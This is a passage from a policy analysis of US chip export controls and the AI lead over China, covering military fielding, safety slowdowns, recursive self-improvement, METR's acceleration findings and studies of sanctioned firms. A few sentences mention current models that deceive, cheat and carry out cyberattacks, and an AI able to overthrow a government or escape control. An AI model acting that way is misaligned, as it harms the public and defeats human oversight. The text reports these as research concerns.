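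Repairing a software flaw also limits its use in attacks. Once an American company publishes a repair, Chinese users can install it too, and American intelligence agencies can no longer use the flaw against them.

### A lead that reaches the armed forces

Anthropic expects governments to put new AI capabilities, such as autonomous targeting, into the field within weeks. The history of aircraft carriers suggests that it can take armed forces many years. In a war, what counts is the lead in the field:

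lead in the field = lead in models + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead in models but needs 24 months to field a new system. If China needs 15 months, the American lead in fielded systems is three months. If China needs 10, China is two months ahead. A longer lead in models could make up for slow procurement, but the United States could also speed up procurement, which depends much less on what China does.

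Triolo finds no evidence that any military is using an advanced generative model that could decide a future conflict, or that DeepSeek directly supports the Chinese government. Anthropic reports that China's army has deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both could be right, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and the army can run them without the company's help.

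A military edge that will soon expire is most valuable to a government prepared to use it quickly. Deterrence requires an edge that lasts, so a steady 12-month lead would deter better than one that swings between 4 and 20 months.

### Time for safety, and something to bargain with

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of that era's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use the extra time to learn a lot from them.

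A lead can supply that time, because the leader can slow down for as long as the follower needs to catch up. Gaining an extra year or two therefore requires a lead of 12 to 24 months, unless the follower slows down too. ChinaTalk estimates the current lead at about nine months, including models that American labs have finished but not released.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks developers should stop improving frontier algorithms until security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) are good enough to continue, rather than for a set length of time. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If so, the lead that matters for safety is today's, because a larger one in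 2028 would come too late.

Anthropic also argues that a large advantage would put the United States in the best position to talk to China about AI safety and give it leverage on AI governance and trade, but it doesn't say how large the advantage must be. Leverage of this kind depends on having something to trade, such as looser chip controls, which a government committed to the largest possible lead cannot offer. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, argues instead that if superintelligence requires a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China.

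### Does self-improvement reward the front-runner?

The most ambitious purpose of a lead is to gain a decisive advantage through recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group says the central question is whether full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, would abruptly give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. A lead of a few months might be enough if the change is abrupt and the country holds the lead at the right moment, but no particular size of lead is decisive if the change is gradual.

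The best evidence on how far this has gone comes from METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main findings:

| Question | METR's answer |
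|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks? | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| What do benchmarks show? | Growth 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Why? | Mostly AI's help with research; not faster growth in training compute |
| Will something stop it within a year? | No significant bottleneck found, but low confidence |

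Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this but said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. METR did not simply endorse Anthropic's account, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

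Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce this result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation has four steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
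2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by a factor of between 2² and 3², or four to nine.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.
4. Anthropic's staff report a similar number, about 12, for the most capable internal model.

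The square root in the second step also suggests why chips might matter more once AI does research. With a sixteenth of the leader's experiment compute and equally productive staff, a follower would make a quarter of the leader's progress in methods. If AI systems did the research and ran on the same scarce chips, the follower would also have a sixteenth of the leader's research labour, and would make a sixteenth of the progress. Anthropic makes this argument qualitatively, saying that an advantage in compute compounds into an advantage in algorithms. The calculation leaves out spillover, which could give the follower many of the same methods with little effort.

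METR's finding concerns one American company, and nobody has published comparable evidence for Chinese labs. Suppose American progress doubles in speed while China is seven months behind. A year later the gap depends on what happened to the Chinese pace:

| Pace of Chinese progress | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| Doubles when Chinese models reach the level at which American progress sped up | 7 months | 7 months |
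| Doubles at once, through learning from American models | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

The third case is the least likely as long as Anthropic keeps the models behind the speed-up internal. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, staff reported a gain from the best unreleased model twice as large as the one they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the first case, the usual backward-looking measure would show a modest change even though the wait for Chinese models to catch up had nearly tripled.

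Forecasters disagree about how abrupt the change will be. Cotra writes that simply extrapolating the acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, though diminishing returns could slow it. In Patel's debate, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would lead AI to surpass every human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil gave about 20%. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but grants that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work.

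Triolo called the decisive advantage theoretical and five to ten years off, but he was writing before METR's assessment, which makes such a long wait less likely. An early breakthrough would also leave export controls less time to work. The delay that ChinaTalk expects from the rental rule, for example, would take until the end of 2028 to build up. To have a decisive advantage, the winner would also need to be able to control what it has built. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

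### Why 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic's May 2026 paper gives the most specific version of the goal, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its favourable scenario, American labs release capabilities in 2028 that China does not have until 2029 or 2030. This forward-looking gap has a size and a date, so analysts could eventually check whether the United States had achieved it.

The paper says that such a lead would be enormously advantageous and would give democracies time to set rules for AI, but it does not derive the size of the lead from any purpose. Four months later, Amodei wanted a year or two for safety work, which matches the paper's range. But the paper also gives cyber defence, military strength, diplomacy and world markets as reasons for the lead, and these need leads of different lengths.

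On present evidence, chip controls and action against distillation could get the United States to the lower end of the range, but no further. Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the conversion used earlier, 3.25 months for each doubling, that would give a lead of about 11 months if copying stopped completely. A 24-month lead would require about 170 times as much compute. The conversion comes from past trends, and AI self-improvement could change them in either direction.

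Anthropic says little about what should happen once the target is met. In its 2028 scenario the lead is already 12 to 24 months and still growing, but the paper doesn't say that controls could then loosen. Amodei had suggested a natural end point in a January 2026 essay reported by SiliconANGLE. He argued that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that the "critical period" for building extremely capable AI would probably fall within those years. On that view the lead only has to last through the critical period, although nobody has said how to tell when that period is over.

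Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers. In its favourable scenario, Chinese companies win customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and describes its potential market as $30 trillion. However, Anthropic has given up some business through its policy. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said it was the first leading AI company to refuse service to firms majority-owned by companies based in China, wherever those firms are located. The commercial interest doesn't make the target wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for the missing derivation.

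### What other goals would count as success

Triolo would return to a sliding scale, which aims for a fixed margin. Supporters say this would keep American firms in the Chinese market, pay for their research and let them see what Chinese companies are doing. Under this policy, a steady gap would be a success even if American firms sold more in China.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants China to depend on American chips. Rhodium Group describes the argument that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance and give up the leverage that dependence could bring. Nvidia makes the chips, so it gains from this policy whether or not the leverage materialises. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the stock market fell so far after Huang resigned in November 2026 that President Trump intervened to have him reinstated, so the government has its own reasons to protect Nvidia's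 business.

Opponents doubt that sales would keep China dependent. Thompson sets out both sides in *The five most important debates in AI right now*. One argument against is that Beijing has spent more than $200 billion on its chip industry since 2014, starting long before the controls. China's restrictions on H200 imports in 2026 also suggest that its government sees the danger of dependence. Dependence gives the United States leverage only if it is willing to cut off supply, and each threat to do so gives China another reason to buy from Huawei.

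A third goal is the largest share of the world market. Selling chips to China can conflict with it. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, Chinese companies run their AI on American chips, so Huawei can export more of its own, and Chinese data centres can win customers in poorer countries with cheap, slightly weaker models. America's partners may also not want to depend on America. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls American chip policy inconsistent and unpredictable, and advises friendly countries to diversify their AI infrastructure.

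Others would prefer negotiated limits or a rough balance. Amodei wants both negotiated limits and a lead. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, his plan has four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The model for a speed limit on AI is SALT, the talks that produced limits on American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Those talks made progress after the Soviet Union had nearly matched the American missile force, which suggests that a deal does not require a large lead.

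The same event can count as a success or a failure depending on the goal:

| Goal | An observation that counts as success | A goal under which it is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible lead | China's lag grows to 20 months while Huawei takes over its home market | Chinese dependence |
| Fixed margin | China's lag stays at 12 months for five years | Largest possible lead |
| Chinese dependence | Chinese labs train on Nvidia chips and their lag falls from 12 months to four | Fixed margin |
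| World market share | Most countries rent American AI, and China buys no American chips | Chinese dependence |
| Negotiated limits | Both countries' best models stay just under an inspected cap | Largest possible lead |

The United States has pursued all of these to some degree since 2022, except perhaps negotiated limits. Officials can therefore easily find a success to report in any year, whatever happens to the gap between models.

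### A race with no finish line

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among American policymakers that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. That belief implies a finish line, but Anthropic rejects the idea of one and expects an unending contest for advantage. Critics can then object that export controls and their costs would have no end either. Triolo cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found the controls impose significant costs on the American firms whose technology they protect.

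Many reasonable policies, such as border defense and disease control, have no end date. Governments decide how much protection they want from these policies and what they will pay for it, and they review both decisions. Supporters of a lead could do the same. For example, they could aim to stay 12 months ahead in cyber skills for as long as defenders need 12 months to repair their systems. Officials could then check each year whether they were meeting that goal.

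### What a wide lead may provoke

A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. Triolo argues that chip controls have already had this effect. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export magnets and seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for cars, electronics and American missile guidance systems. Triolo expects replacing these Chinese supplies to cost the US government hundreds of billions of dollars. But China announced the measure two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so chip controls were at most one of its causes.

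A wider gap also makes theft more worthwhile, since there is more to take. Critics of export controls expect China to rush if it fears being left behind for good, whereas Anthropic expects both sides to rush if they are nearly level, with companies skipping safety tests and governments hesitating to regulate. Anthropic points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. That is a reason to worry about how Chinese labs behave, but it doesn't show that they would be more careful if they were further behind.

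The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of such a race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players choose whether to race or pause based on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control of AI would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply does not make it stop.

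A larger prize for the winner also leaves fewer situations in which an agreement makes sense. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China led. Such statements signal to Beijing that the prize is enormous. The model's results follow from its assumptions and are not evidence about how Chinese leaders think, but they point to a drawback that measuring the lead in months cannot capture. Even a defensive lead could make an agreement harder if American officials describe it as a way to win everything.

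### Slowing down without losing the lead

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. Under the plan, each company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and governments would seek agreement with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei opposes stopping, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

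The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within two days. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). At the end of the month, the White House published an accord with the technology companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

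Amodei's plan is for the United States to slow AI development while staying ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he would keep China from overtaking by maintaining chip controls and acting against model theft and distillation. In effect, the controls would build a lead, and slowing down would use it up. These policies are consistent if the lead is meant to gain time for safety, but not if the goal is to make the lead as large as possible, because the United States would then value the lead too much to use it.

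How much of the lead a slowdown would use up depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American progress. Suppose American labs work at half speed and start seven months ahead:

lead left = 7 − months of slowdown × ½ × (1 − share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress)

| Share that depends on American progress | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | China 5 months ahead |
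| Half | 4 months | 1 month |
| All | 7 months | 7 months |

These are months of progress at the original pace. The losses would come early, because Chinese labs could keep learning from models already on sale but would have less and less to copy over time. mtslive's *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress mostly follows American progress, the United States could slow the whole field without a treaty, but admits that its evidence is mostly a few interesting tweets. It proposes measuring the share of each foreign model that derives from public American ones. ChinaTalk's estimate that followers would be about twice as far behind without American help broadly supports the idea, but it measures the size of the gap, not this share.

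ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American labs' compute, or on their use of AI to do research, would erase much of the lead but probably not all of it. By the earlier conversion, American labs that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months of their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argues that America's compute advantage carries over to its models.

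The other option, delaying releases, would use up less of the lead but would do little about recursive self-improvement, because research would continue inside the companies. METR found that models Anthropic had not released were speeding up the company's research.

Enforcing a speed limit would also require a way to measure the speed of AI progress. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but an inspector would still need access to the company's models to check it. METR had eleven weeks of unusually open access to a company that had invited it in, and its estimate of the acceleration still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. An agreement with China would require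 similar access to laboratories in both countries.

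## Whether results can be credited to chip denial

Whatever a country wants a lead in AI for, the size of the lead doesn't show what produced it. To judge chip denial, an analyst also needs the counterfactual, which here is the gap that would exist if the United States had never restricted chips:

effect of chip denial = actual lag − lag without chip denial

Nobody can observe the second term. With an actual lag of seven months, all of these are possible:

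| Lag without chip denial | Effect of chip denial |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 months gained |
| 7 months | None |
| 10 months | 3 months lost |

The last row could happen if the controls pushed Chinese companies into inventing or building things they would otherwise have bought.

### Two common arguments

Many critics reason that the controls must have failed because China is close behind, but this inference is weak where Chinese companies used chips that the rules allowed. The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* (2024) reported that some people thought Chinese companies could overtake the American leaders. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) called hardware controls futile and pointed to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, which Tencent ran on Nvidia's H20, a chip the rules then allowed. The model's success is a reason to doubt where the Bureau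 of Industry and Security drew the line, but it is little evidence of what Tencent could have done without the chips.

China's lag in chipmaking does not by itself show that export controls are working, because Chinese chipmakers were years behind before the October 2022 controls and might have stayed there anyway. Supporters of the controls still cite the lag as evidence that they work. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, saying in 2024 that Chinese technology was "years behind" and that "export controls are working".

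CSIS warns that without agreed measures of success, people alternately praise and condemn the controls. Both arguments compare China with the United States, but the effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual progress and the progress it would have made if it could have bought any chip it wanted.

### What else changed

American companies have spent far more on AI than Chinese ones, and would have done so without any controls. If companies in both countries could buy the same chips, the spending plans in Chan's testimony would give each of the four largest American spenders, on average, about nine times as much compute as Alibaba. By the earlier conversion, the increase from nine to the actual ratio of 16 between leading labs adds less than three months to the American lead. This probably understates the effect of the controls, because Alibaba might have budgeted more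 if it could have bought Nvidia's best chips.

China's government also restricts imports, as it did with the H200s held up in Hong Kong, so Beijing might have refused at least some of the chips that Washington withholds. Spillover can also hide an effect, as explained earlier.

Because enforcement is weak, the rules in practice may have very different effects from strict denial, so the two need to be assessed separately. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* points out that Congress had not raised the export agency's budget since 2010, despite giving it more to do. The agency's blacklist, the Entity List, applies to specific addresses, so a company can move equipment from a listed chip factory to an unlisted one on the same site. Suppose China would have 4 units of compute without controls and 1 under perfect denial, and that perfect denial would therefore add 6.5 months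 to the lead. Rules that achieved half of that reduction would leave China with 2.5 units and add only 2.2 months, about a third as much.

The delay before chip controls show an effect also makes results hard to attribute to them. Chips that Chinese companies bought before the rules tightened in 2023 and 2025 still had to be installed in data centres and used to train models before results were visible. If a stock of chips matches the computing capacity of the largest American site when a ban begins, and that site keeps doubling every seven months, the stock has a quarter of the site's capacity after 14 months and a sixteenth after 28. Judging the controls early therefore understates their effect, while judging them later requires separating that effect from everything else that happened in the meantime.

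It isn't clear when the controls began. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* notes that many in the industry date the new period of controls from May 2019, when the bureau restricted exports to Huawei. An analyst who treats 2021 as the year before controls is using a year when Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, was already under restrictions.

Controls might also slow the United States by reducing American firms' sales. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates that complete decoupling from China would cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales in the first year. Complete decoupling is much more drastic than anything the United States has done, however, and the CSIS study found no effect on innovation from the controls so far.

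### Shortages, delays and changes of plan

The most direct evidence comes from Chinese companies. In July 2025, days after launching Kimi K2, Moonshot publicly acknowledged that the model was very slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Mint also cites a report that DeepSeek had delayed a model to avoid the same problem. These statements, along with this year's warnings from Tencent and Alibaba, make it hard to argue that Chinese developers have all the chips they want.

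A statement is more credible when making it could hurt the speaker. A start-up that wants Beijing to let in Nvidia chips benefits from claiming a shortage. Tencent's president was talking to stock analysts, who could have marked the shares down, so that admission is more believable. But American developers run short of chips too, and a shortage shows only that demand exceeds supply, not how many months further ahead the models would have been with more chips.

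A lab's change of hardware is also hard to credit to chip denial alone. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. A lab wouldn't take on that work without pressure, but some of the pressure may come from its own government.

Chip shortages may also have changed how Chinese labs release models. Mint argues that they publish weights partly because foreign hosts can then serve users whom the labs cannot. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) compares how often developers copied language-model projects and other projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around four American policy dates, including 7 October 2022 and 2 December 2024. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October date, and DeepSeek released R1 seven weeks after the December one. Either release could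 have led developers to copy more language-model projects even if the Commerce Department had done nothing.

### What studies of firms found

Economists usually estimate a policy's effect by difference-in-differences. They measure the change among affected firms and subtract the change among similar firms that the policy did not affect. The October 2022 rules covered every company in China, so economists have no unaffected Chinese AI lab for comparison and have had to study older or narrower export controls instead.

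Liu and colleagues make the cleanest comparison. In 2006 the United States proposed to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of goods with possible military uses, then dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. They compare Chinese firms that had imported goods in the remaining 59 categories with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped ones. Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90%, and imports of them from all countries fell by 55%, so other countries did not make up the loss. The affected firms raised research spending by 49% and patenting by 41%. Among their Chinese suppliers, patent applications related to the controlled goods more than quadrupled.

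This is good evidence that controls can provoke a response, but weaker evidence about AI chips, which depend on machines and memory that only a few companies in the world can make. Officials also dropped the 18 categories partly because those goods mattered less to China's military, so the selection wasn't random.

Studies of the Entity List disagree about how listing affects innovation. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that listed Chinese firms produced fewer and less-cited patents. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors, which suggests that losing collaborators hurt them as well as losing parts. Zhang et al. (2025) found that listing increased patent applications among companies on China's stock markets. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised research spending relative to firm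 size by 16.58% in the following year.

Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025) may explain part of this. It found that listed firms' assets fell while their research spending did not change significantly. If a firm's assets shrink by 14% and its research spending stays the same, its research intensity rises by about 16%. More strictly sanctioned firms received larger subsidies, and the others built up inventories.

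Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing a Chinese firm under U.S. export controls cuts its revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but has no significant effect on its solvency. Their data do not show whether listed firms set up new companies to carry on the same business, so some of the lost revenue may have moved to such companies.

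A firm cut off from its suppliers may well sell less and patent more, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. None of them can be converted into months of AI lag. At most, they are a reason not to assume that a sanctioned company will either collapse or carry on as before.

### Estimates based on compute

The conversion from compute ratios to months gives a rough estimate of the effect on models, if spillover saves Chinese labs the same share of compute either way:

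effect in months = 3.25 × log₂(actual ratio / ratio without controls)

| Leading labs' compute ratio without controls | Months gained, if the actual ratio is 16 |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6.5 |

If the bottom row is right, the controls account for nearly the whole gap, and Chinese labs would have caught up without them. The spending comparison suggests an answer closer to the second row, though I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

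An estimate of this kind also assumes that compute produces better models, so it cannot be used to show that denying chips makes no difference. Even the compute ratio can be a poor guide to the effect of policy, because different policies can lead to the same ratio. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, a ratio of 5 in 2030 could result either from strict enforcement and fast growth in Chinese chipmaking or from loose enforcement and slow growth.

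### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The analyst Dan Wang, whom Liu and colleagues quote, concludes that American restrictions have on balance accelerated China's drive to innovate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings analysis arguing that engineers learn to use compute more efficiently when it is scarce. The strongest reason to expect an effect on chipmaking is that the controls gave Huawei customers. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with it to build training systems, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Customers bring a chipmaker revenue and find faults in its software. Huawei also plans to remove American components and design tools from its whole supply chain.

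However, much of the effort began well before the chip rules, including Beijing's heavy spending on chips, which dates from 2014, and its Made in China 2025 programme. Simple comparisons of before and after can therefore mislead, as Huawei's research budget shows. By Hayakawa and Yang's figures, it rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, or 19% a year. In 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, it jumped 30% to 131.6 billion. It then grew by only 7% a year, to 161.5 billion in 2022. The 2019 jump may have been a response to the listing, but the budget was already growing quickly.

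SMIC began producing 7-nanometre-class chips in 2022, which surprised many experts. It must have done most of the development before the October 2022 export controls, though it had been on the US Entity List since December 2020 and so was already subject to some controls. Chinese spending on self-reliance started too early for the October 2022 rules to have been its original cause, but that doesn't show how much American pressure since 2019 has added to the drive.

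For the lead in AI, how much the controls spur Chinese chipmaking matters more than whether they spur it at all. Even if Huawei had made all of its 2026 chips because of the controls, they would replace less than a third of the computing power of the three million H200s in McGuire's example of unrestricted sales. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory also limit Huawei's output, while controls on finished chips increase demand for its chips. The balance could change over ten years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the gap between U.S. and Chinese models should widen in the near term, but that Chinese AI could become less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time.

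### The autumn of 2026

A sudden policy change can act as a natural experiment, letting an analyst compare results before and after an event that nobody arranged for research. The rule on overseas rental, in force since 19 November 2026, looks like a good candidate at first. A week later, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times carried a Reuters report that Z.ai was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters. Moonshot reportedly expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

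The dates don't support blaming the rule for Z.ai's delay so far. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and operators that already provided the rented computing have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. A source blamed the delay so far partly on American defences against distillation, and expected the rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Some providers may still have pulled out before the licence deadline. Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries.

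Artificial Analysis also revised its index that autumn, so at least three things changed within a few months. They should leave different traces:

| Change | What should slow | Who should suffer most | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against distillation | Updates to existing models | Labs that learned most from American models | From autumn 2026 |
| Rule on overseas rental | New models that need large first-stage training runs | Labs that rent most abroad | Mainly after February 2027 |
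| Revised index | Nothing, since only scores change | Labs weak on the added tests | At once |

The first two rows follow Chan's distinction between pretraining, the long first stage that builds a model's basic abilities, and the later stages that refine them. Distilled answers are most useful in the later stages.

Comparing labs could also help. Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Suppose Moonshot's interval grows from six months to twelve, while that of a lab that trains at home grows from six to nine. Both labs would share three months of the increase, so only Moonshot's other three could plausibly come from the rental rule.

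Unfortunately, Alibaba and Moonshot also appear in Anthropic's accusations of distillation, so the labs most exposed to one change may also be the most exposed to the other. Chinese labs are also adapting. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe and has begun distilling models from Google and Meta, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November, built on a model a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5, and says that a new design lets it perform like a model with two to three trillion parameters. METR's evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic had already sped up, which could widen the gap even if nothing had changed in China.

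Tom's Hardware projects a nine-month lag, but its projection relies partly on the defences against distillation. Even if the projection comes true, the lag would not by itself show that chip denial caused it.

Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, should be more informative. It would come out in January 2027 on the company's usual six-month schedule, but the source expected a delay until about the middle of that year. The delay could lengthen the national lag by up to six months, but only if no other Chinese developer set a record in the meantime.

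### What earlier benchmarks got right and wrong

In the 1980s the Pentagon tried to measure the American technological lead over the Soviet Union by publishing a yearly table comparing the two countries in 20 technologies. A version in the CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986) puts the United States ahead in 15 and level with the Soviet Union in five. Arrows marked the technologies where the balance was changing, and all but one pointed towards equality.

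The tables usefully separated the technologies from one another, and separated what laboratories could do from what armed forces had, since the Pentagon compared deployed weapons in another table. But the arrows didn't show how fast a lead was changing. A ten-year lead would get the same arrow whether it was shrinking by a year or by a month every year, although it would last a decade in the first case and more than a century in the second. The ratings were also expert judgements that outsiders could not recalculate, published in a document that presented the Pentagon's own research programme.

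In a discussion reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue* (1988), the retired Air Force general Robert Marsh said that the American lead was narrowing across most technologies. Another panellist described Soviet schoolchildren practising on cardboard keyboards because the country couldn't produce enough computers. Counting the arrows in the tables would have missed the field that the panel thought most important. The tables also didn't try to separate the effect of Western export controls from that of Soviet economic problems.

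The supercomputer controls of the 1990s came closer to a proper test. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argued in *Building on the Basics* (1995) that such controls rest on three premises: that important security problems need powerful computers, that rival countries could use them, and that governments can control their sale. The first two give a reason for the policy, and the third makes it feasible.

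From these premises the study derived two bounds, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Below the lower bound, computers were so common that nobody could control them. The upper bound was the performance needed for the least demanding military uses above that level. A threshold made sense only if it fell between the two. The study found groups of such uses starting at about 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, and its forecasts imply the following:

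| Date | Uncontrollable up to | Room for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | Up to 7,000 |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | 7,500 | Up to 10,000 |
| End of the decade | More than 16,000 | None, unless officials find more demanding uses |

This test is valuable because it could fail. Goodman and colleagues also wanted the government to repeat it at least once a year. In a 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged that controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

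The weak point was the evidence behind the bounds. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the study in *Export Controls* (1998) and found no empirical support for calling the computers uncontrollable. For instance, the number of sales at which the machines became hard to track could be anything from 200 to several thousand. The study listed what the American military did with such computers, but not what China or Russia could do with them, because the government hadn't collected the data. Officials relaxed the controls anyway, and could not explain why they chose 2,000 MTOPS as the limit for military buyers in those countries.

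The measures of the result were also poor. Approved export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). They fell because fewer sales needed a licence. Over 21 months, China bought 77 high-performance computers without individual licences.

MTOPS then stopped being a useful measure for export controls. By 2000 the threshold for countries such as China was 28,000 MTOPS, but engineers could link ordinary machines into clusters that reached 70,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective for this reason, and reported that government and industry experts considered MTOPS outdated. Goodman and colleagues had anticipated clusters but had given them little weight in their bounds. A later GAO report, also called *Export Controls*, describes a further rise to 190,000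 MTOPS in 2002, almost a thousand times the level controlled in 1993. By then the threshold was following the market and no longer corresponded to any limit on what a rival's military could do.

The November 2026 rule avoids part of that mistake by counting a data centre's total performance, but the limits on chip sales still apply to each chip separately.

### A test fixed in advance

A fair test of chip denial would use separate rows, as the Pentagon's tables do, and allow for a finding of failure, as the 1995 study does. It also has to track each step from chips to the use of AI, because a change in use is little evidence that denial worked if access to chips did not change. The values below are proposals based on the estimates already given.

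| Link | Indicator | Prediction if denial works | Date | Result against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, in H100-equivalents | No more than 4% | Output in 2028 | 8% or more |
| Compute | US installed compute divided by all compute available to Chinese firms | About 12 | End of 2027 | 7 or less |
| Compute to models | Delay in major new models at labs that rent abroad, compared with other Chinese labs | Longer | End of 2027 | The same or shorter |
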